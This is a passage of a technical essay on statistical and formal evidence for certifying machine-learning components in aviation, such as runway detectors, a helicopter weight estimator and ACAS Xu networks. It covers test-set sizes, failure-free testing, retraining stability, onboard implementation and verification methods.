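independent examples. For an estimate within 0.01 at 99% confidence, this is 5.3 / 0.0002, or about 26,500. That is nearly five million times fewer than 124 billion, and the number of weights makes no difference.

The smaller number of examples is enough only if developers use the test set sparingly. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on it, but warn that doing so without careful control can invalidate the guarantee. Under the finite-family formula, developers who fix 100 models in advance and choose the one with the best test result need about 49,500 examples for the same accuracy.

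Developers normally build each version after seeing how the last one did. Suppose a separate certification team holds the test images and reports only "fail" until a version passes. The developers then learn nothing about the images from a failure, so twenty attempts count as twenty models fixed in advance, and 41,500 examples are enough. Durand and colleagues propose a looser arrangement, in which the team returns the evaluation results and may describe the general characteristics of the failures. This helps developers improve the detector, but each description also helps fit the next version to the test set, so the formula no longer applies. Testing the final version on a fresh test set would solve the problem.

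Hoeffding's inequality accounts only for random sampling error. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023) states the further goal that acceptable performance on the certification data should imply performance in the operational domain. Collecting more images doesn't help meet that goal if they come from the wrong mixture of conditions.

### When no failures appear

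An estimate within one percentage point is useless for a target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. A tester who expects hardly any failures can use a simpler calculation. If a detector fails on each approach with probability p, it gets through n independent approaches without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be at most 5% for any detector as bad as p, which requires

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

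For a p of 10⁻⁴ this is about 30,000 failure-free approaches, or 46,000 for 99% confidence.

Good detectors often fail this test. One with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure. Allowing up to three failures raises its chance of passing to 46%, but the test then needs 77,500 approaches to give the same confidence. Extending the test after the first failure is not legitimate, because the calculation assumes that the tester fixed the rule in advance.

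Xwing, where Durand works, owns a cargo airline that makes more than 400 flights a week with 35 aircraft. If every flight yielded one usable approach, collecting 30,000 would take 75 weeks, which is slow but possible.

The amount of test data needed grows quickly if the error-rate limit has to hold in each kind of weather. Gariel and colleagues suggest setting maximum error rates for specific weather and lighting, because a good average can hide a high error rate in rain. If one approach in ten is rainy, collecting 30,000 rainy approaches requires 300,000 approaches in total, or more than fourteen years of flights.

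### A thousand frames of one landing

A camera records many frames per landing, so a developer may have a hundred thousand test images after a fairly small flight campaign. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, though, and the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors on two frames of the same landing are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. For L landings with M frames each, the effective sample size is

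L × M / (1 + (M − 1) × ρ).

With 100 landings, 1,000 frames per landing and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 100,000 / 500.5, or about 200 independent frames. Keeping only ten frames from each landing would give 182. Recording more frames per landing cannot raise the figure above 200, but doubling the number of landings doubles it.

A tester can't estimate ρ if the detector made no errors in the test, because there is no evidence of whether its future errors will be scattered or clustered. A cautious tester can avoid estimating ρ by treating the share of wrong frames in each landing as one example and applying Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any value between 0 and 1. This method requires 26,500 landings. The landings must also be independent, so fifty landings at one airport on one hazy afternoon can't be counted as fifty examples.

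The certification set of Durand and colleagues contains 3,488 real images from nine flights. If a detector made no errors on it and all the images were independent, its error rate per image would be below 0.09% with 95% confidence. If each flight counts as one trial, the same result shows only that the failure rate per flight is below 28%. The per-image figure is too optimistic, and the per-flight figure is the appropriate one for a target per approach.

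### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need the following times to demonstrate the limit for each failure class by failure-free operation:

| Failure class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
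| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument about ordinary software. They modelled a program that receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with probability p, so that the probability of failure within t hours is

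1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt).

If the probability of failure during a ten-hour flight is to be 10⁻⁹, the mean time to failure must be 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

Butler and Finelli examined whether developers could reach the target sooner by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over six successive versions. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

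Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and repair bring diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of operation.

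They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the program for a long time without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. This problem is worse for neural networks. A programmer can often show that a repair affects only a few lines, but retraining can change every weight, so the count of failure-free approaches has to start again.

Simulation appears to make this much testing feasible. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can verify extremely low failure rates if a system receives inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. They rule this out for flight controls, which process at least ten inputs a second. A landing detector might qualify if each approach counts as one input. If a computer can render and check an approach in one second, a thousand computers could test three billion approaches in about five weeks.

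The obstacle is then the realism of the simulation, which would have to include every condition that matters at the level of one in a billion, each with the right frequency. If it omitted a single hazard that occurs once in 100 million approaches and always defeats the detector, the actual error rate would be at least ten times the limit. Simulated approaches can reveal failures, but handling all of them correctly cannot establish a rate of 10⁻⁹.

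### Lower targets

Most engineers respond by placing lower demands on the learned function. EASA's current refusal to accept items at Level A or B also lowers these demands, because a Level C function normally belongs to the major class, for which a fleet needs about a year to complete the test.

This works only if the classification is right. The hazard table in Durand and colleagues classifies a missed runway as a major failure but an erroneous latitude as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach. A detector that misplaces the runway corners could contribute to an erroneous position. The less strict target is therefore justified only if other equipment catches misplaced corners, and the applicant needs evidence for that equipment too.

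### Redundant channels

Two systems that each fail on one approach in a thousand would both fail on one in a million if their failures were independent. If their failures have a correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

If the two channels' failures have a correlation of 0.1, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher than if they failed independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, since confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million takes three million approaches. Two runway detectors trained on the same images are unlikely to fail independently, because neither has been trained on wet runways under a low sun. A camera and a satellite navigation receiver are a better pair, since glare does not affect the receiver.

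*Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, by Burns and Littlewood, describes a two-channel arrangement that avoids measuring the dependence between the channels' failures. Channel A has a very low failure rate, and channel B is simple enough that it may contain no faults. If B is perfect, the two never fail together, and if it is not, the pessimistic assumption is that B fails whenever A does. The probability of a joint failure is then at most A's failure rate multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. With a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ for A and a 1% probability that B is imperfect, the bound is 10⁻⁶.

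A neural network could only be channel A, because nobody expects one to be perfect. Channel B might be a short conventional program that compares the detected runway with the navigation data. The 1% is a judgement about the program only, but "perfect" has to cover its inputs as well, because a correct comparison doesn't help if the navigation data are wrong.

### Filtering over time

If a detector errs independently on 0.1% of frames, 63% of approaches with 1,000 frames contain at least one error. But a landing system does not have to rely on a single frame. Daedalean's landing aid uses a conventional filter to combine the estimated positions over time, and EASA credits the filter with preventing the probability of error from building up from frame to frame. A filter can reject a position that implies an impossible jump, such as 200 metres in a thirtieth of a second.

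Filtering works well against isolated errors, but glare that shifts the corners in the same direction for ten seconds produces a smooth and plausible track. The formula for two channels also applies to two frames. If each frame is wrong 1% of the time, both are wrong 0.01% of the time when errors are independent, but 0.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. The applicant should therefore test the filtered output over whole approaches, although each approach then counts as a single trial again. EASA's example similarly sets requirements on the distribution of errors over sequences of frames.

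### Prior belief

If test results are the only evidence and every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Tests are rarely the only evidence, though, and previous experience with similar systems can justify more confidence. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) studies how to turn an expert's partial belief into a cautious claim.

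Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a detector fails on no more than one approach in 100,000, but has no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the detector always fails, so the average failure probability is about 1%. A thousand failure-free approaches rule this out. The worst case is then a detector that fails about once in 1,000 approaches but passed the tests by chance, and the average drops to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Without the expert's judgment, the same tests support an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻³.

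Most of the improvement comes from the belief, so the belief needs a good justification. For conventional avionics, an expert can point to decades of service by programs developed in the same way. Nobody has such a record for learned functions, so the argument from belief is currently the weakest reply to Littlewood and Strigini. It should become stronger as approved systems accumulate flight hours.

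### Searching for the failures

A tester can also choose informative tests instead of drawing them at random. Durand and colleagues use an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation. It fits a quick-to-compute approximation of where the detector fails, here as a function of distance and glide slope, then runs the simulated approach that should improve the approximation most. Weighting the failure region by how often aircraft fly there gives a failure probability. After 33 tests the estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³, well above the target of 10⁻⁴. They stopped early to show what an applicant could do about a failed requirement. One of their remedies is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

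The method needs few tests because it assumes that failures form regions with regular shapes in the listed parameters. Random tests don't need that assumption, but 33 of them would have a 72% chance of missing a failure region that covers 1% of approaches. A guided search does better if earlier results point towards the region, but they won't if the failures depend on a parameter that isn't listed, such as snow beside the runway. The method works well for finding weaknesses, but an applicant who wants to claim an error rate of 10⁻⁴ still needs to confirm the result on independent approaches.

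### Margins from conformal prediction

The methods so far estimate how often a detector is wrong. Conformal prediction instead adds a margin to each output, wide enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any frozen model:

1. The developer sets aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training and measures the largest corner error in each.
2. The developer sorts the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
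3. For 99% coverage, the developer takes the 990th, since (999 + 1) × 0.99 = 990. Suppose it is six pixels.
4. In flight, the system draws a circle with a radius of six pixels around each predicted corner.

The four circles then contain all the true corners with a probability of at least 99%. This is because, if the new image is of the same kind as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten largest.

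This reasoning requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new image with any earlier one would not change the probabilities. A change of season or a scratched lens violates this requirement. Successive frames from one landing also violate it, so the developer should take one frame from each of 999 landings.

The 99% is also an average over all conditions. If one approach in ten is rainy and every miss occurs in rain, the circles contain the corners on only 90% of rainy approaches. Developers can calibrate the circles separately for rain if they have data from enough rainy approaches.

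A miss rate of 10⁻⁴ also requires a lot of data here, at least 9,999 images. With exactly that number, the margin equals the largest error among them, so one bad label could make the circles too wide to be useful. Conformal prediction suits a landing aid better at 95% or 99% coverage, where the position filter can use the width of the circles to set how much weight it gives the camera.

### A certificate for small disturbances

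Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a statistical certificate for AI systems in general, modelled on aviation. First, an authority sets an acceptable probability of failure and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. Testers then use two existing tools to check whether the system meets the limit.

The first tool, RoMA, takes one input and creates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the network gives any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often a score would cross the failure threshold. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of inputs, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

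RoMA's estimates came within 1% of the true values on small collision-avoidance networks, where an exact calculation is possible. It took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test with typing errors in text, RoMA estimated 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%.

This accuracy is good enough for comparing two networks, but Levy and Perl apply the scheme to a car's emergency braking system with a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. A difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times that limit. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, and a thousand altered copies would normally include none beyond about three and a half, so a test for normality can't confirm the shape of the tail where such failures lie.

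Hoeffding's inequality can't practically support the claim, because bounding an average to within 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, which would take 73,000 years at a million per second. The limit also depends on whether errors are counted per hour or per image. At ten images a second, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour corresponds to roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per image if errors are independent.

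The certificate is also narrower than an error rate, because gRoMA tests only inputs that the network already classifies correctly. A detector could miss 5% of runways in undisturbed images and still get an excellent score on the rest. An applicant could offer the result under LM-12 as evidence of stability for a stated range of disturbances, but would need a separate test for accuracy.

The scheme assumes that future inputs resemble the sampled ones and that disturbances occur as often in service as in the simulation. If the scores are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores are, and marking the rest of the range as uncertified. An authority would have to check that the narrower range still includes the glare and sensor noise of ordinary flights. The certificate does not cover out-of-distribution inputs, which Levy and Perl leave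 to a runtime monitor. The applicant therefore has to increase the certified failure rate by the risk that the monitor misses such an input.

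## Whether retraining gives the same model: a helicopter weight estimator

An error rate measured on a test set applies only to the trained network that was tested. Retraining on slightly different data, or just from different random starting weights, produces a different network. How similar the two networks are depends on the stability of the learning algorithm, which applicants analyse under EASA's objective LM-11. Airbus Helicopters is developing a function that estimates a helicopter's weight from the way it takes off. Stability matters here because the engineers want to be able to retrain the network and load its new weights without changing the software.

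### Estimating weight at takeoff

Helicopters normally have no sensor that weighs them in flight. Operators instead add up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload, using pessimistic values to be safe. According to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026), a better estimate would improve terrain warnings and let maintenance staff calculate more accurately how much life remains in mechanical parts.

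The network makes a single estimate of the helicopter's weight from a record of 14 flight parameters, including speed, altitude and engine power, at 25 moments half a second apart. It is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type suited to data that arrive in sequence. An LSTM reads one moment at a time and carries a set of memory values forward. At each step it computes "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. This network has one LSTM layer that reads the record both forwards and backwards, and a final layer that combines the results.

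The network must run within a millisecond, so it has to be small. A 900 MHz processor that does one multiplication per clock cycle can use about 36,000 weights at each of the 25 steps in that time. ResNet-50, the core of the runway detector that Durand and colleagues describe, has about 25 million weights.

The training data come from Airbus helicopters in ordinary service around the world. Nobody weighed the helicopters in flight, so the weight labels are calculated. *Method for training at least one artificial intelligence model* (2024), a patent document for this kind of estimator, describes a program that adds up the known weights and stores the example if it passes at least one consistency test. One test compares the total with readings from sensors on the landing gear. Another only checks that the pilot entered the required information, so a wrong entry would pass. If crews regularly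 underestimate baggage, the network can learn to underestimate weight too, and a test set with the same kind of labels will not reveal the error.

On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum takeoff weight, below the 3% limit. For a helicopter with a maximum of 5,000 kg, that is 95 kg, or roughly one passenger. The estimates accounted for 84.9% of the variation in weight, above the required 80%. The team's sample-size calculation implies that the average error is about 6% of the range between empty and maximum weight, which is the part the network has to estimate.

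Valot and colleagues also used bootstrapping to estimate how much chance could have affected these figures. They drew 2,110 errors at random from the test results, allowing repeats, 10,000 times. With 99% confidence, the average error was below 2%. Bootstrapping treats the samples as independent, which is doubtful if many come from the same few helicopters. It also resamples the test results of one frozen network, so it can't show what a second training run would produce.

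The team assumes that the safety assessment will assign the estimator to Level C, which is within EASA's current limit. Valot and colleagues distinguish stability under changes in the training data from numerical stability, but test only numerical stability. They require the normalised output to move by less than 0.001 when every input changes by the smallest step the computer can represent. Their robustness requirement covers only numerical overflow, not adverse conditions such as gusts, and they leave the detector for unfamiliar inputs to later work. *Towards Learning Assurance for In-Flight Machine Learning-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Mechouche, Fabre and Valot, 2026) adds a method for monitoring the operational design domain, which condenses each flight record into a few numbers and sets limits on them.

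LM-11 is therefore still open for this estimator. EASA's MLEAP project does not provide a ready method either, because its stability work dealt with noisy inputs to a finished model.

### From stability to a bound

Stability also offers another route to a bound on the generalisation gap. Suppose that a developer trains on n examples, replaces one of them, and trains again. The learning algorithm has uniform stability β if the loss (a measure of error) on any input z changes by at most β:

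|loss(A, z) − loss(A′, z)| ≤ β

Here A and A′ are the two trained models. The limit has to hold for every possible training set, every replacement and every input.

A low β implies that the model would have done nearly as well on each training example without having trained on it. The training error is then a fairly honest guide to the error on new data. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, turned this idea into a bound. In the form printed in the course notes *Chapter 11 Algorithmic Stability*, it is

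gap ≤ β + (nβ + M) × √(2 log(1/δ) / n)

where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of weights does not appear, which makes the bound look promising for networks. With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a δ of 0.01, it gives the following results:

| β | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 (no information, since the gap cannot exceed 1) |

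Because the bound contains the product nβ, it shrinks as the data grow only if β falls faster than 1/√n. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) replaces most of the penalty from nβ with logarithms. This helps with large data sets, but a developer still needs a value for β.

Mathematicians can calculate β for some simpler methods. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region) and the developer adds a suitable penalty on large weights, β = C²/(λn), where λ is the strength of the penalty and C depends on how steeply the loss can rise. But a deep network's loss has many low points, and a small change in the data can send training towards a different one. A large network can also memorise a mislabelled example. If that example is replaced in the training data, the loss on it may rise from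 almost nothing to the maximum, which makes β useless as a bound even if the network hardly changes elsewhere.

Retraining experiments cannot fill the gap, because they can establish a lower bound on β but not an upper bound. The random starting weights are another difficulty. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) extends the theory to algorithms that involve chance, but the aircraft carries the result of one particular run.

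Even a known β would not measure how much two models' weight estimates differ, which matters to the crew. If one model estimates 95 kg too much and another 95 kg too little, their absolute errors are equal, so the change in loss is zero, but their estimates differ by 190 kg.

### Retraining as an experiment

A developer can measure such differences directly. For the weight estimator, the experiment might go like this:

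1. Retrain with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples, and change nothing else.
2. Return to the original seed and leave out a different tenth of the helicopters each time.
3. Restore the data and shift 1% of the labels by 100 kg, as if crews had forgotten a passenger.
4. Run all the models on the same held-out takeoffs. Record each model's average error, and how far the models' estimates differ for each takeoff.

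The first step provides a baseline. If models trained with two different seeds already differ by 80 kg in their weight estimates for a typical takeoff, a difference of 85 kg after removing some helicopters from the training data is weak evidence that those helicopters affected the model.

A developer can use simple statistics to decide how many times to retrain the model. If 20 models trained from randomly chosen seeds all meet the accuracy requirement, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than 14% of seeds would fail. With 300 successful runs, the limit falls to 1%. That many runs should be practical for a network as small as this one, though not for a large image network.

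Two models can have the same average error and still give different answers on individual takeoffs, so comparing average errors is not enough to show that retraining gives the same model. Suppose a yes-or-no alert warns when the helicopter is too heavy for a planned manoeuvre, and two models for it are each wrong on 100 of the same 10,000 takeoffs, an error rate of 1%. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the number of disagreements is 200 minus twice the number of shared errors.

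| Takeoffs that both models get wrong | Disagreements | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 (expected if errors are independent) | 198 | 1.98% |
| 0 | 200 | 2% |

The location of the errors can matter more than their number. If the first model's errors are spread evenly, it gets about 5 wrong among 500 takeoffs from hot, high airfields. If all 100 of the second model's errors fall among those 500 takeoffs, it gets one in five of them wrong. Although the two models have the same overall score, an operator in the Andes would have good reason to prefer the first.

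Two models that each have an average error of 95 kg can give weight estimates that differ by up to 190 kg on average. An applicant could justify a pass mark for LM-11 by comparing that difference with the error that the terrain warning system can tolerate.

Disagreements are also easy to count because counting them requires no labels. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 2% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 1%. But a low disagreement rate does not show that the error rate is low, because models trained on the same faulty labels can all make the same mistakes.

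### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the best-known experiment of this kind, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 to name the objects in photographs. The copies differed only in their random seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary test images was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

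The researchers then tested the copies on altered images. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the original. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on the altered ones. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the training data allow many solutions that score equally well, and chance determines which one the developer gets.

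Two copies gave different answers on 16% of ordinary images and on 51% of images from ObjectNet, a set that shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The second figure somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the copies were wrong on about three quarters of the ObjectNet images and could disagree by choosing different wrong answers. Their accuracy on ObjectNet varied by only 0.2 points. The strongest corruptions are also harsher than anything most developers would include in an ODD.

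The team's medical example is closer to an avionics problem. They trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. For two of the copies, the relationship between confidence and accuracy was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. Similarly, two weight estimators that look interchangeable now could behave differently on a later helicopter with a new airspeed sensor.

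A developer can try to avoid the problem by training many models and keeping the one that does best under difficult conditions, but needs a second test set to tell whether that model is better or was mostly lucky on the first. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tests this approach for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that small changes cannot alter the answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On a data set called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

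### Only one of the models flies

An applicant could object that all this is irrelevant to safety. The helicopter will carry only one set of weights, so the networks the developers discarded can't affect passengers. A large enough test on fresh, representative data bounds the frozen model's error, even if training produced a good model by luck.

The objection is correct for the conditions that the test covers, where retraining evidence cannot improve on a direct measurement. But no test set covers every part of the ODD well. If twenty retrained estimators agree on ordinary takeoffs but scatter by 300 kg at high altitude in strong wind, the data evidently do not determine the answer there. The frozen model's estimates in those conditions depend partly on chance, and the developers know where to collect more flight data. Retraining is therefore useful for finding where the data are sparse,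 although agreement among the models would not prove that the data are adequate.

Reproducibility only partly addresses the concern about instability. Under CM-01, EASA wants applicants to keep the data sets and tools under version control, so an investigator who suspects a bad batch of labels can rebuild the same network. This works even with an unstable algorithm if the seed is the same. But stability matters when the investigator removes the bad labels and retrains to find out whether they caused the fault. If a new seed alone changes the estimates just as much, the investigator can't tell from one comparison whether the labels were responsible.

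Updates are the best reason to test whether retraining gives the same model. Airbus Helicopters stores the network's weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for data that influence a program without changing its executable code and that developers manage separately. Engineers can therefore install a retrained network without redoing the evidence for the code. But each retraining can produce a different model, so an authority has to decide how much of the earlier evidence about the model still counts. Results from many retrainings would show what kind of change to expect, but the new weights would still need to be tested. The applicant should agree with the authority in advance how large a change in individual estimates triggers a wider review.

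Variation between seeds also makes it harder to show that an update is an improvement. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a study of medical imaging, adds this variation to the usual statistical comparison and finds that developers need stronger evidence to claim that one model outperforms another. If the estimator's average error falls from 95 to 92 kg after a year of new data, but changing the seed alone moves it by 4 kg, the new data may have contributed nothing. The new network could still be the better one to install, but its developers could not attribute the improvement to the data or expect a similar gain from the next update.

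### Carrying the network to the aircraft

Developers train the network on ordinary computers, so they also have to show that the version on the helicopter is the same model. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes this "semantics preservation" as the main aim of the implementation process in the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983. Valot and colleagues proceed as follows:

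1. They export the trained network to ONNX, an open file format that lists its operations and weights.
2. They replace operations that suit aircraft computers poorly.
3. They rebuild the calculation in Scade, a modelling tool with a qualified code generator, and produce C code.
4. A script copies the weights into a separate file with a checksum, which the computer verifies when it powers on.
5. They compile the code for the aircraft's processor and link it to the weights.

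In the second step, the engineers change the model itself by replacing two of its functions with a clamp, which turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. One is the smooth curve that a standard LSTM uses to compute its gates, which requires exponentials that take time to compute. The other has no upper limit. If the clamp reduces accuracy, they propose to continue training until the network meets its requirement again. EASA allows changes during implementation only if they preserve the model's behaviour, and any others require a return to the verification of learning. The accuracy tests and any retraining experiments therefore have to use the clamped network.

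With the clamps in place, the engineers can prove that no intermediate value will overflow. They start with the permitted range of each input and calculate the widest range each operation could produce. For example, each step can add at most 1 to a memory value, so the value cannot exceed 25 after 25 steps. To cover future updates, they require the combined size of each layer's weights to stay below that of its random weights before training, and they check every new set of weights. A retrained network that passes this check will not overflow, but its estimates may still differ from the old ones.

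The team's test for equivalence is strict: on every test input, the onboard output must equal the trained model's output in every bit. Eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format passed. The ninth used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one go and rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 rounds to 5.61, and subtracting 5.60 leaves 0.01. Without the intermediate rounding, the result is 0.0088. A stricter compiler setting disabled the instruction and restored the match. (The passing combinations include some that use 16-bit integers, and those can presumably match only a reference model that already uses the same integers.)

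If the onboard model's outputs exactly equal the trained model's, every test result for the trained model carries over, but some processors and compilers make exact equality hard to achieve. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) instead allows a small difference. It uses an earlier estimator with three bidirectional LSTM layers, 20 inputs and 16 time steps. The estimator's average error was 0.053 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the limit was 0.07. If the onboard output never differs from the trained output by more than 0.017, the onboard average error cannot exceed 0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07. The engineers repeated this calculation for each performance measure and used the smallest tolerance, 0.008.

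| Version of the earlier estimator | Largest difference on 4,288 samples | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer digits | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | No |

The tolerance of 0.008 is too loose as a worst-case guarantee. It is derived from the requirement on explained variation with a formula that uses the model's average signed error, 0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. In the worst case, every onboard difference makes an estimate's existing error larger. The formula should then use the average absolute error, 0.053, which lowers the tolerance to about 0.003. The avionics version still passes by a factor of more than a thousand, but the 16-bit floating-point version becomes borderline.

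Both methods compare the two models only on sampled inputs. The 2025 paper suggests that the test set may be the wrong sample for this comparison, although EASA's IMP-08 relies on it. Developers choose test data to represent normal takeoffs, but rounding causes the largest errors where large numbers nearly cancel or a small difference is repeatedly amplified. Valot and colleagues leave a proof that the difference stays within the tolerance to future research. They add that developers could bound the probability of exceeding the tolerance, which might require a special sampling method.

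## Whether small input changes alter the output: ACAS Xu

EASA's objective LM-12 concerns the stability of one frozen network when its input changes slightly, whereas retraining experiments compare different networks. Researchers often test methods for verifying this stability on ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system whose table of encounters LNE examined for MLEAP. Its networks are small enough for mathematical proof, so they help show how useful a proof is as evidence, but they are a poor guide to what can be proved about networks that process camera images.

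### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of systems meant to succeed the collision-avoidance equipment now on airliners, which often raises false alarms. Its designers modelled an encounter as a series of steps, at each of which the drone can receive one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Each advisory can lead to several new positions, each with a known probability. The designers assigned a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to a needless alert. A computer works backwards from the end of the encounter to calculate the expected penalty of every advisory in every state, and stores the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current state in this table and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

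The raw results fill hundreds of gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizontal table still exceeded 2 gigabytes after the designers thinned it out by a factor of about 180. A recent flight management computer has only 512 megabytes of memory.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The best-known set has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network takes the other five numbers (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and outputs five penalties. It has six hidden layers of 50 nodes each and about 13,300 weights and biases. The 45 networks together take up about 2.4 megabytes.

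### Stability stops at a boundary

EASA defines stability as inputs within δ of x giving outputs within ε of f(x). This suits the penalties, which are continuous quantities, but not the advisory. Even a perfect table has a boundary between encounters that require a left turn and those that require a right turn, where the slightest change in bearing flips the advisory. Near this boundary, an applicant has to verify another property, such as that neither advisory turns the drone towards the other aircraft.

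The nodes of the ACAS Xu networks use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so the networks' response consists of many linear pieces. EASA's MLEAP report describes the response as linear and argues that the networks therefore satisfy LM-12 almost automatically. But a linear piece can be steep. For example, ReLU(1000x) rises from 0 to 1 when x moves from 0 to 0.001. Showing that the networks satisfy LM-12 still requires working out how steep the pieces are.

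### Sampling, solving and bounding

A function with two inputs is enough to compare the main methods:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the point (1, 0), the output is 0. Suppose each input can vary by 0.1 and the output may change by at most 0.3.

The simplest check is to draw random inputs from this small square. After a thousand draws, the largest output will be just under 0.2, and the tester will have found no violation. After 3,000 draws without a violation, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that violations fill less than 0.1% of the square.

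Random draws become much less informative as the number of inputs grows. For example, a function that adds up 1,024 pixel changes, each between −1 and 1, has a worst case of 1,024. In random draws the positive and negative changes mostly cancel, so the largest sum in a thousand draws will be around 60. Attack algorithms do better because they follow the network's gradient towards a bad input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no bad input exists.

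A solver checks whether any input in the square gives an output beyond 0.3. Each ReLU either passes its input on or blocks it. Once the solver fixes each ReLU to one of these two behaviors, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to check. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both stay between 0.8 and 1.2, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on and f equals 2x₂. The output therefore lies between −0.2 and 0.2, which proves stability. If there had been a violation, the solver would have returned an example. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so in principle 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of passing and blocking. Solvers can rule out most of them in groups, but in the worst case the solving time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

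Abstract interpretation pushes the whole square through the network at once, using a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible value. With intervals, the calculation is:

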